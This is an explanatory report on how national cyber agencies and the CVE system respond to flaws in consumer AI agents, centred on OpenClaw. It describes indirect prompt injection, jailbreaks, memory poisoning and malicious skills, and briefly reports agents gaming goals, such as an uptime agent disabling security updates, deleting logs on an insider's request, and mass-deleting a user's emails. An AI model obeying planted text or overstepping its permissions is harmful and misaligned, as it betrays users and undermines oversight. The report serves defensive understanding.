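# How government cyber agencies are responding to vulnerabilities in consumer AI agents

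## AI agents and the way software flaws are reported

A consumer AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions for an individual user through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. A chatbot can describe flights, but an agent can also book one, pay for it and write to the hotel. To do such jobs, the agent has to read text from strangers, who can sometimes plant text in a web page or email that makes the agent act against its user's interests.

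National cyber agencies have started to publish warnings and guidance about consumer AI agents, some of it specifically about one agent, OpenClaw. Researchers who find flaws in agents mostly report them through the process that engineers set up for ordinary software: a private message to the supplier, a fix, and an entry in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). That process suits a mistake in a line of code, but it is much less clear that it suits a weakness in a trained model or in how the model handles the text it reads.

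### The parts of an agent

The language model in an AI agent takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox itself, so an ordinary program around it does that. The program sends the model the supplier's standing instructions, the user's request and any material the task needs, then reads the output. If the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as one to fetch the ten newest messages, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model produces an answer for the user instead of another request.

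An agent's tools are the operations it can perform, such as searching mail, opening a page, running a command, or making a payment. Many agents also have a memory, which is text that the program saves in one session and feeds back in a later one, so harmful text may still affect the agent days after it gets in. A skill is an add-on, often written by a third party, that gives an agent new instructions or tools. The agent also needs the user's credentials, meaning a logged-in browser, a password, or an access token that a mail provider accepts in place of a password.

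An agent's credentials give it both access to private data and the power to act. A mail provider lets anyone or anything with a valid, full-rights token read and send mail. Many older programs have both powers too, but a mail app sends a message when somebody presses a button, while an agent sends one when the model's output contains the request. Incoming mail partly determines that output. A supplier can request a narrower token that allows reading but not sending, but the agent then cannot answer mail. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners recommend against granting agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This advice is awkward for consumers because most of what the product does depends on access.

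### One mailbox, three levels of weakness

A user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's mail, which contains eleven messages from people the user knows and one from an unknown roofer. Below the roofer's offer is an instruction for any software reading the message to list it first, and the agent puts the roofer at the top of its summary. This error does no harm, but the same agent may have other faults at very different levels of the system.

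A flaw unrelated to the roofer would arise if the program saved each finished summary to a web page and its developers forgot to put a login check on that page. Anyone with the address could then read about the user's mail. This is an application-level flaw, an error in the ordinary code around the model, which a software update can fix. The page would be just as open if the model were perfect or if a human secretary had typed the summary.

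The roofer's place at the top of the list points to a prompt-level weakness, in which a system fails to stop text from an untrusted source from acting as an instruction. The program gave the model the user's request and the roofer's mail together. It may have labeled the mail as material to read rather than instructions to follow, but the labels are also text, and how well they work depends on the model's training. Without changing the model, developers can turn off the tools for sending and paying while the agent reads outside mail, or have the program ask the user before it does anything irreversible. These measures limit what a planted sentence can achieve, but neither would have kept the roofer off the top of the list.

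A model-level weakness is one in the behaviour of the trained model itself. An example would be a model that, when tested on its own, often follows requests inside a stranger's email even though the email is clearly labelled as something to summarise, and that does the same whichever company's program surrounds it. Fixing this requires retraining or replacing the model. The company selling the agent often rents the model from another company and can do little except switch to a different one. Retraining also changes many behaviours at once, so nobody can point to a corrected line of code afterwards to show that the fault is gone.

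In practice, prompt-level and model-level weaknesses overlap. A better-trained model would follow the roofer's sentence less often, and a better-designed program would limit what the sentence could affect. The person who finds the flaw sees only a summary that lists a roofer first, and usually cannot tell from it how much each weakness contributed, or whether to write to the company that sells the agent or the one that trained the model.

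### Who attacks whom

The roofer's sentence is a small example of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. This is indirect prompt injection because the text was in something the agent read rather than in a message typed to it. The attacker is an outsider, and the victim is the user, who may never see the sentence.

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained or told it to refuse. The user is the attacker, and the target is the developer's rules. If a mailbox's owner gets an email agent to write something its developer forbids, no outsider gains anything and the mail is as private as before. People understandably confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, because both use words to make a model misbehave and an injected text may include a jailbreak to get past a refusal.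 The difference matters for reporting because an injection can give an outsider the user's access, which is the kind of problem security teams have always dealt with. It is harder to say whether a jailbreak, which gives the user forbidden output, violates a security policy or only a content policy.

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert dated 30 November, covers a separate problem, that of attackers who run their own agents, using programs in which a language model automates stages of a break-in. (The alert uses "super intelligence", or SI, where most other documents use AI, as do US federal papers of that autumn.) By then CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. In these incidents the agent does what the person running it wants, and the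 victims are other people's networks. According to CISA, the frameworks change only the speed of attacks and the number of targets, not the techniques attackers use or the vulnerabilities they exploit. It therefore gives familiar advice, which is to patch promptly, take machines off the open internet, divide networks into segments and use login methods that resist phishing. The alert contains almost nothing to help the owner of a consumer agent judge whether the agent is safe to connect to a mailbox.

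### From discovery to patch

The missing login check is the kind of error the ordinary reporting process was built to handle, so it serves as the example here. In this process, called coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells the supplier, meaning whoever develops, maintains or provides the product. Publication waits until a fix is ready or an agreed time has passed. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) is a recent official guide to how suppliers should handle this process. The agency wrote it with the US National Security Agency and national cyber teams from Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

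Suppose somebody notices that the summary page opens without a password. The finder looks up the supplier's disclosure policy, which should give an address for reports, list the kinds of testing that are off limits, and promise not to take legal action over good-faith research. The finder tests only enough to confirm the flaw, then sends a short report with a summary, an estimate of the impact and a minimal demonstration. The supplier should acknowledge the report within a set time, and CISA and its co-authors suggest two to three business days. They also want suppliers to keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook or accidentally disclose them.

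Next, the supplier's staff confirm that the flaw is real and judge how much risk it poses, because the risk determines how quickly the developers must act. The developers write a fix and, ideally, let the finder check it. They should also search for the same mistake elsewhere in the product, since a login check forgotten on one page may have been forgotten on others.

During this process, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns the flaw a CVE ID, a public number that lets everyone identify the same flaw. The number can be reserved well before publication. Once the fix is out, the CNA publishes a CVE record describing the flaw and the affected versions, and the supplier publishes an advisory with instructions for customers. The advisory should be on a public web page that doesn't require a login.

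The last step is for the user to install the update, and the user's copy remains vulnerable until then. This is the practical case against silent fixes, in which the supplier repairs a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes. The CISA guide cites CERT/CC, a long-standing coordination team at Carnegie Mellon University, for the observation that users are far less likely to install such fixes. A server-side issue, meaning a flaw in software on the supplier's own computers, does not require this step, because the supplier can repair it without the user doing anything or even knowing. The flaw in our imaginary summary page would probably be server-side, since most suppliers would host the page themselves.

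The supplier and the finder negotiate how long to keep a flaw secret. The agencies warn against long embargoes because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and they add that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. An embargo on a flaw in a model used in dozens of products would have many participants.

### Who assigns, who coordinates, who scores

The CVE Program dates from 1999. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, maintains it and CISA sponsors it, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign most of the numbers, each within an agreed scope. Many are suppliers who number flaws in their own products, while others are research groups, bug bounty firms or national teams. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) apply to all of them, using MUST for a duty, SHOULD for a recommendation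 and MAY for a free choice. The rules do not prescribe any disclosure policy. Numbering and disclosure are separate systems, though they usually operate in parallel.

Suppliers have a strong position. The CNA with the most fitting scope, often the supplier, has the right of first refusal on numbering a flaw. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines to number it or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether it is a vulnerability. If the Root decides that it is, it must have another CNA assign the number within a further 72 hours. A finder who has kept the flaw private, as coordinated disclosure requires, gets less help. If the supplier's CNA says that no vulnerability exists, the finder has to use the dispute procedure.

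Suppliers do not have to be CNAs, and hobbyists who write agent skills rarely are. For suppliers that are not, MITRE acts as the CNA of last resort. It prefers the supplier to make the request, but accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or cannot be reached and the claim is valid and new. Disputes tend to arise after a record is public, when the supplier contests it, sometimes because it had no process for handling reports.

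A CERT is a team, often part of a national cyber agency, that issues warnings and helps handle incidents and vulnerabilities. In disclosure, it acts as a go-between, which is useful when a supplier does not answer or when one flaw affects several suppliers. CERT/CC is also a CNA with a wide remit, but according to its *What is CVE?*, it generally numbers only the vulnerabilities it coordinates directly, and not those in products that another CNA handles. CISA also coordinates cases. It used CERT/CC's online platform, VINCE, from 2020 until 17 September 2026, when it moved to its own platform, VINCE-NT (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*). The new forms use "supplier" for vendor, developer or maintainer, "reporter" for researcher or finder, and "component" instead of "product". "Component" is a better fit for a model inside somebody else's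 agent, though there is no sign that CISA had models in mind.

The record must identify at least one affected product with details such as supplier, name, version and date. It must also include the type or cause of the flaw, a prose description and at least one public reference other than the record itself. Once a CNA makes a number public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

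Reports usually describe a flaw's cause using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of kinds of weakness. The open summary page would be classed as missing authentication. Developers elsewhere can then look for the same kind of mistake in their own code. Severity comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a set of fixed questions into a number from 0 to 10. The questions include whether an attacker can get in over the network, whether an account is necessary, whether a user has to do something first, and how bad the effects are. These are easy to answer for the open page. They are harder to answer for the roofer's sentence, because the user asked for a summary but did nothing with that message in particular, and a sentence that works on one run may fail on the next.

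The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new record, typically within an hour. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then "enrich" it by adding a CWE category, a CVSS score if it has none yet, and a machine-readable list of affected products that a company can match against what it has installed. NIST used to aim to enrich every record, but in April NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to. Submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and staff could not keep up, even though they enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year.

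NIST now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software used within the federal government, and flaws in "critical software" as defined by a presidential order. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when the CNA has supplied one. An agent that people run at home could easily meet none of these criteria, although certain agents could arguably qualify as critical software because the definition covers some programs with privileged access to a computer. If it meets none of them, the public record will consist largely of what the CNA wrote, and the CNA is often the supplier.

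### What the rules count as a vulnerability

Everything above assumes that the flaw is a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's current rules (version 4.2.0, in force since 25 August 2026), a product has a vulnerability if somebody can exploit a weakness in it, or several together, and so damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also describes a vulnerability as conditions or behaviour that let someone violate a security policy, whether that policy is "explicit or implicit". Confidentiality concerns who can read the data, integrity who can alter it, and availability whether the system works when its users need it.

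The weakness must be in a product, and the rules advise against assigning numbers for products that were never publicly available. Somebody must be able to exploit the weakness, and there must be a security impact, such as more access for an attacker. Behaviour that is merely wrong or embarrassing should not qualify. The open summary page clearly meets these conditions, but the roofer's sentence is arguable. A stranger altered what the user saw, which looks like a loss of integrity, and most users would consider it an implicit policy that strangers do not give orders to their agent. But the damage was a badly ordered list. If the sentence had caused the agent to forward the other eleven messages, few people would doubt the security impact.

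Several of the more detailed rules bear on agents, even though their wording is general:

- A CNA must not treat the type of technology, artificial intelligence included, as its sole basis for deciding whether to assign a number.
- CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. A model-level weakness that nobody knows how to repair is not ruled out on that account.
- Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, particularly where they are surprising or allow direct exploitation. An agent that arrives with permission to send mail unasked might fall under this, unless the supplier has documented the setting well and people widely know of it.
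- Getting past a detection technique that is "inherently imperfect" should not count, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. Many defences against prompt injection are filters that catch most planted instructions and miss some.
- General-purpose code that somebody wrote to be malicious must not count, while a product that somebody has tampered with may. A skill written as malware from the start and an honest skill that an intruder later altered could therefore get different treatment.

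Deciding how many CVE numbers to assign is even harder. Flaws that developers can fix independently of each other should get separate numbers, and products that share the same vulnerable code share one. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, each insecure implementation gets its own number if there is a secure way to use that functionality; otherwise, all of them must share a single number. For twenty agents built on one model, the count therefore depends on whether there is a secure way to let a language model read email from strangers. Engineers disagree on that, and a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that is uncertain should give each known vulnerable agent its own number.

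The rules explicitly leave much to judgement. Where a supplier determines that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should accept the finding, but no equivalent rule covers a supplier's denial. A CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a CVE ID, so that people can identify and discuss what the rules call a "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus forms around such an issue, the CVE Program must consider whether to change the rules. The dispute over whether a model can have a CVE ID at all may lead to such a review.

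## National warnings about the OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct by chat message. From February 2026 onward, public authorities in Europe, Asia and Australia published warnings about it. Some give the number of a flaw and the version that fixes it. Others mostly advise users on how to run the agent, because much of the danger comes from the access it needs to work, which updates don't remove.

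### A hobby project with millions of users

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025. It began as a hobbyist's "vibe-coding" project, in which a language model writes the code from plain-language requests, according to *Case Study* (2026), a report by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Users message OpenClaw through WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack. It typically runs on a language model from an outside company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It can read and write files, run code, draft mail and keep a calendar. It also has a long-term memory, and users can add skills from public marketplaces such as ClawHub.

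The agent was first called ClawdBot, which led to a naming conflict with Anthropic over its Claude model. It was then renamed Moltbot, which criminals began to impersonate, and has been called OpenClaw since the end of January 2026. Several official notices also list the older names, since people who installed the program in December might not otherwise recognise it. According to the security company Conscia, Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a foundation is planned for the project.

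OpenClaw spread fastest in China, where users took the phrase "raise a lobster" from its red lobster logo. Fortune (2026) described nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen one Friday in March to have the company's engineers install the program on their laptops. Cloud providers offered their own versions, and local governments offered grants to start-ups that built on it. By mid-April the project claimed more than three million users worldwide, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026).

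Many of those people had probably never set up a server before, and OpenClaw behaves rather like one. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which walls a program off from the rest of the computer, the agent has all the permissions of the account that installed it. It can open any file the user can, including those where it keeps its own access keys. Conscia reported that scanning teams had found more than 30,000 installations that anyone on the internet could reach, many with no login. The security firm Koi also found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. By Conscia's figures, the later count was around a fifth of the registry.

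### The first warnings, in February

The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2026), published on 2 February, describes one flaw, CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. If OpenClaw opened a web page controlled by an attacker, the attacker could run code on the user's computer and take the keys and data stored there. The centre considered developers and organisations that automate their work most at risk. It knew of no attacks at the time, and it recommended installing the update immediately and watching for signs of intrusion.

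The flaw was at the application level, although it sounds like prompt injection because it is triggered when an agent reads a hostile page. The Belgian centre gave it a CWE category for errors in moving resources between zones of trust, and version 2026.1.29 fixed it without requiring a model to be retrained.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a broader warning three days later. It had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*, which cited Reuters. The ministry told organisations to check what they had exposed to the public internet and to strengthen logins and access controls. Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent* noted that the warning was not an outright ban.

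On 12 February the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned of major security risks in AI agents "such as OpenClaw". It called on people not to use such experimental agents on systems that hold private or confidential data. The Dutch government later backed this advice, and State Secretary Aerdts urged great restraint with such agents in a reply to questions from parliament on 29 April (Aerdts, 2026, *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*). The state secretary's concerns included hijacked accounts and leaked data, as well as problems that no security patch addresses: users may lose track of what an agent does and where their data ends up, and it may be unclear who is responsible for the agent's actions. Aerdts did not announce a ban, and said that a 2025 survey of generative AI in Dutch government had found no sign of frequent use of autonomous assistants.

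Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) gave stricter advice than the others on who should use OpenClaw. While the agent was still new, the BSI recommended it only for IT professionals who know how to configure and secure servers, and advised them to run it on a dedicated system or in a sandbox, as osna.fm's *BSI Issues AI‑Agent Security Guidelines* reported. This recommendation excludes people like the retirees in the Shenzhen queue, but it has no legal force. The agency also criticised the open exchange of skills, many of which contained malware.

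The BSI's response team, CERT-Bund, catalogued OpenClaw's bugs individually. For instance, BSI (2026) published a notice on a flaw that let an anonymous attacker run code remotely. One CERT-Bund list reached 67 security issues, most of them rated "high", according to heise online's *Over 60 security vulnerabilities in AI assistant OpenClaw resolved*. The project's own advisories gave no CVE numbers for these issues at the time, so users could not look them up there by number.

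ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency response team, published its first notice on OpenClaw on 25 February. *OpenClaw* (2026) is mostly secondhand and gives a security company's blog as its source. It relays the Dutch warning, along with Microsoft's advice to run agents in isolated environments, check the origin of skills, and prepare to wipe the system and change all credentials after an incident. It also warns that ordinary password-stealing malware can copy OpenClaw's configuration files and the keys in them. ThaiCERT cited no CVE numbers and imposed no restrictions, but it cautioned businesses against running the agent in production systems.

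### March: China's alerts and restrictions

Belgium's centre issued a second *Warning* (2026) on 6 March about seven critical vulnerabilities, which it located in the plugin that connects OpenClaw to Nextcloud Talk, a chat service. It again advised patching and monitoring. Three days later, the Western Australian government's WASOC published *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) for administrators, listing six of the same seven vulnerabilities. The two notices disagree about which versions are affected. The Belgian notice lists all plugin versions before 2026.2.6, while the Australian notice lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29. Releases between the two are therefore vulnerable only according to the Belgian notice.

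CNCERT, China's national CERT, issued its alert on the evening of 10 March. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who found any way in could easily gain full control of the system (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). Several medium- and high-risk vulnerabilities were already public, but press accounts of the alert give no CVE numbers. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that CNCERT also described prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages to make the agent reveal a user's keys. TechNode also listed accidental data deletion and malicious plugins as risks. CNCERT asked institutions and individuals to isolate the agent on the network, manage credentials better, check where plugins come from and install patches.

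The industry ministry followed on 11 March with guidelines known as the "six dos and six don'ts". They came from its vulnerability-sharing platform, the NVDB, which is separate from the American NVD. Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) carried the full text, and it is unusually concrete. The platform took four uses of the agent in turn: office work, software development, personal assistance and financial trading. For the personal assistant, it listed four dangers:

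- Excessive permissions could let the agent read, change or delete any file.
- Attackers could break in over the internet.
- Prompt injection could make the agent run dangerous commands, or hand it over to an attacker entirely.
- Keys stored as plain text could be stolen.

Users should give the agent access only to the folders it needs, connect through an encrypted channel, encrypt their keys, and either block high-risk commands or require a second confirmation for them. For trading, the platform warned that poisoned memory could cause wrong trades and that an agent without an emergency stop might place orders uncontrollably.

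The response was harsher within the Chinese state. Government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations to superiors for checks and possible removal. The ban also covered some employees' personal phones on the company network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). These accounts come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and Reuters could not immediately verify them (Parashuraman, 2026, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*). The Tom's Hardware headline *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* claims more than this evidence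 supports. None of these reports suggests that China banned private citizens from using the agent.

More Chinese bodies issued warnings and guidance over the following days. *China's cybersecurity agency issues warning on AI agent OpenClaw* (Zhao, 2026) reports that a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned on 13 March about the growing number of installations open to the internet. The centre said that the default configuration accepted connections from any outside address and that remote access required no authentication. It added that the agent might ignore its user's instructions or exceed its permissions during a task. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a safety manual for users, according to MLex's *China warns users of risks from 'OpenClaw' AI agent, urges tighter controls*.

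CNCERT's last document was its most useful for ordinary people. On 22 March, it and the Cyber Security Association of China published guidance with separate advice for individuals, enterprises, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Under the guidance, individuals should install OpenClaw only on a dedicated device, a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) or a container (a lighter form of the same separation). They should also avoid everyday work computers and administrator rights, keep private data out of the agent's environment, and use the latest release (CGTN, 2026).

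Hong Kong issued its own notices. Its CERT, HKCERT (2026), told organisations on 12 March to assess outdated versions, third-party skills and permissions together before adopting such an agent. On 16 March the privacy commissioner, PCPD (2026), reminded organisations and the public to understand the privacy and security risks before using OpenClaw "and other agentic AI". Hong Kong also restricted government use and, unlike the mainland restrictions, this instruction can be attributed to a named official. RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Sun Dong, announced on the same day that all government units had received instructions not to install the program. The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026) quotes Sun as saying that the instruction applied to computers linked to the government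 network.

Also on 16 March, Thailand's ThaiCERT passed on CNCERT's alert, again through a press article. Its *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) focuses on indirect prompt injection. It explains that an agent asked only to summarise a page can end up sending private data to an attacker, and that in some chat apps this may happen without the user clicking anything. The notice also advises turning off automatic updates for extensions, because an attacker could slip malicious code into one. That makes sense for skills written by strangers, but it seems at odds with everyone else's instruction to update as fast as possible.

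The number of warnings somewhat overstates how many agencies had examined OpenClaw themselves. Thailand relayed warnings from the Netherlands and then China, and Singapore's case study lists the Chinese guidance among its references.

### Singapore's separate lists for individuals and organisations

Singapore issued its guidance later and had more information to draw on. The IMDA study of 14 May draws on the experience of the government's technology and cyber agencies and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. Two weeks later, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) condensed the study into a page of advice. Neither document imposes a ban. IMDA wrote that the aim was to use such agents with clear limits rather than avoid them, and that giving OpenClaw broad powers "should be an intentional decision" rather than an overlooked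 default.

The study's five groups of risks include malicious skills and the software's immaturity. By late April, the tracking service OpenCVE listed over 400 CVEs related to OpenClaw, more than 100 of them rated high and more than ten critical. Another group is weak access control. For example, OpenClaw may take orders from any participant in a shared Slack channel. The study also lists data exposure, which requires no attacker because the agent automatically sends messages, files and mail to whichever company runs the model.

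The fifth is memory poisoning. An attacker can plant several fragments of text over time, each harmless on its own. The agent stores them, and weeks later they combine into a damaging instruction. Restarting the program does not help because the memory survives.

The Cyber Security Agency's advisory names no individual CVE. It offers individuals six pieces of advice:

- Avoid installing the open-source version on devices that contain sensitive data.
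- Run it under an account with as few rights as possible, not an administrator's.
- Give it no access to sensitive data, such as passwords or bank records.
- Add a skill only when its publisher is trustworthy and its origin can be checked.
- Decide which actions need human approval, especially costly or irreversible ones.
- Update promptly, and regularly replace the keys and tokens that the agent uses.

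The agency's ten recommendations for organisations demand much more. It advises them to split the work among several agents with narrow roles, give each agent its own short-lived credentials, and send all outgoing traffic through a checkpoint that can block it. They should also log every action and test the safeguards by attempting forbidden actions. Approval for payments or deletions should come from a control outside the model, because a written instruction to ask first is not enough. The agency says the list is longer because organisations have higher security needs and a compromise could do more damage.

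The division is sensible, but individuals also need the advice on recovering from a compromise. The advisory recommends that organisations rebuild the agent's environment, including its memory, from a clean copy instead of simply restarting it. Its list for individuals includes nothing on recovery, even though a poisoned memory would survive a restart on a home device too. IMDA's longer study does mention restoring a disk image on a user's own device.

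### What one person can do with this advice

A retiree in Singapore with one laptop might want OpenClaw to sort the mail, keep the calendar and pay the electricity bill. Creating a second, non-administrator account on the laptop takes a few minutes and is probably the most worthwhile of the six steps. The agent has the rights of the account that installs it, so if it is installed from the second account, it usually cannot open the files in the owner's main account.

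Updating is possible but tedious. According to heise online's *Constant patching*, the developers release several versions a week, usually with security fixes, and this will not change in the foreseeable future. IMDA counted over 100 releases by 27 April, or at least four a week since the launch. In its guidelines, the Chinese ministry also advises users to back up their data before each upgrade, restart the program afterwards and check that the patch took effect. Replacing keys and tokens is harder, since the retiree first has to learn what they are and which company's website issues each one.

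Running OpenClaw on a separate device requires buying one or having a spare. CNCERT accepts virtual machines and containers as cheaper alternatives for individuals, but IMDA warns that these alone may not isolate the agent well enough. A separate device protects only what is stored on the user's main computer, because an agent connected to the user's mailbox can read the mail from any machine.

Giving the agent access to a mailbox conflicts with the advice to keep passwords, financial records and personal information away from it, because bank statements and password-reset links arrive by email. IMDA suggests giving the agent its own accounts. The retiree could open a new mailbox for it and forward only harmless messages there, but would then have to sort the mail by hand, which is the task the agent was meant to do.

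The advice on skills assumes abilities that most people lack. IMDA describes a trusted skill as one with publicly inspectable code, a known publisher or a verifiable record of how it was built. The Chinese platform advises users to read a skill's code before installing it. It also advises them to refuse any skill that asks the user to download a ZIP file, run a script or type in a password. Anyone can follow that rule, though installing no skills at all is simpler.

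The retiree can tell the agent to ask for approval before paying, but IMDA cautions that such instructions can be bypassed or "forgotten". A firm control would have to come from the bank or the mail provider, and not all of them offer one. The surest method is not to connect the bank account. IMDA tells individuals to avoid using the open-source version for financial transactions, so the retiree would pay the electricity bill without the agent.

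With these precautions in place, the agent runs in its own account without any skills, and it has access to a calendar and a mailbox of forwarded messages. This setup is much safer but much less useful than the default installation. The BSI's blunter advice, that people without server experience should not use OpenClaw, seems to be a fair summary of the other agencies' lists.

If the retiree keeps the full mailbox connected instead, several risks remain even with every update installed. Both Singapore and China advise against letting the agent or its user read untrusted material, but the roofer from the previous section, or anyone else who knows the email address, can still send it mail. An instruction in that mail may enter the agent's memory and take effect later. The model company still receives whatever the agent reads. The agent may also do damage without an attacker. ThaiCERT cited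 the case of a Meta employee working on AI security who could not stop OpenClaw from deleting a large number of emails. Finally, as the Belgian centre says in all three of its notices, installing a patch does not remove an attacker who has already broken in.

### The case for general advice

For OpenClaw, a warning about each flaw would have worked worse than a list of general advice, such as to install only trustworthy things, even though such lists are easy to mock. Belgium's three notices cover nine CVE numbers, including CVE-2026-41329, the subject of the third *Warning* (2026) on 21 April. By the end of that month, OpenCVE listed over 400 for OpenClaw. No agency could publish a careful notice for each, and users would not read them.

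The notices also came after the fixes. OpenClaw's version numbers appear to be release dates. If so, the patches that Belgium recommended were about four days old in February, four weeks old in early March and three weeks old in April. Someone who updated every weekend would have had at least the second and third fixes well before hearing of the flaws. The April notice is also inconsistent, though this doesn't affect general advice about permissions. Its text says an attacker needs no prior credentials, but its severity rating assumes a low level of access.

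The main strength of restricting the agent's account is that it also helps with weaknesses that have no CVE number. It limits the damage from a missing login check, a malicious skill or a planted instruction, even if the user doesn't know which one caused the problem. Prompt-level weaknesses may have no fix, so limiting the agent's access is most of what an agency can usefully recommend to the public.

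Still, it is harder for users to tell whether they have followed general advice than whether they have acted on a CVE notice. They can check whether version 2026.3.31 is installed, but not whether a skill's source is trustworthy enough or an agent's permissions are narrow enough. The advice also leaves nearly every step to the person running the agent rather than the supplier, including correcting defaults that the Chinese authorities themselves described as fragile. IMDA acknowledges that users face a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. Each recommendation, if followed properly, makes the agent less useful to the retiree.

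### Other agents and AI browsers

The Dutch and Hong Kong privacy regulators warned about a class of agents, using OpenClaw as the example. Singapore's advisory names two variants, NanoClaw and Nvidia's NemoClaw, and tells organisations to verify for themselves whether the variants meet their security requirements. In May, six agencies also published joint guidance on agentic AI in general.

Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) covered a wider range of products, but in a monthly news digest rather than in warnings. IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 3 月号* (2026) includes items on OpenClaw, on indirect prompt injection in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and Superhuman's AI, and on a vulnerability in Microsoft Copilot. The agency states in the digest that it does not vouch for the accuracy of the reports and neither criticises nor recommends any product.

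Neither Singapore's advisory nor the Chinese ministry's guidelines include separate advice on AI browsers, which are web browsers with a built-in agent. Some of the OpenClaw advice, such as approving payments by hand, would also apply to them. The advice on isolation would suit them less well. Their agents are useful largely because the user is already logged in to mail, shops and a bank, and on a clean machine without those logins, they could do little more than search.

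## The joint guidance of six agencies on agentic AI

On 1 May 2026, six cyber agencies from five countries published guidance on AI agents in general, rather than on OpenClaw or any other single product. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States, and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) dated its press release 30 April. The guidance is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, especially organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents. In July, Canada published its own edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026). Its opening differs from the original only in wording, such as telling organisations to adopt agents "cautiously" instead of "with security in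 mind".

The agencies regard agents as IT systems, exposed to many of the same threats as any other. They want organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks instead of treating AI security as a separate discipline.

### Five categories of risk

Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job requires. One example the agencies give is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

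Design and configuration risks come from how a system is set up. In the agencies' scenario, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another firm without properly reviewing its privileges, and the system decides permissions only once, at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on those earlier permission decisions, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

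The agencies use the term "behaviour risks" for cases where agents act in ways nobody intended. An agent assigned to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves its goal in a way that defeats its purpose.

Structural risks arise from the connections among agents, tools and outside data. In the guidance's example, several agents keep replanning an ambiguous task and handing it to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some parts fail, and others produce false output that agents further along accept as true. One of those agents then selects a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system.

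The last category is accountability. For example, several agents jointly approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the logs are too fragmented to trace the error to a particular agent or design choice.

The categories overlap a good deal. The main scenario under behaviour, for instance, concerns an agent that installs software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The model's behaviour is not very strange, since it followed the request. But the agent had permission to delete logs and accepted the request from someone outside the privileged IT group. Developers can correct both of these access-control errors in ordinary code. The uptime agent is a harder case because it involves no attacker and no faulty line of code.

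### The procurement agent

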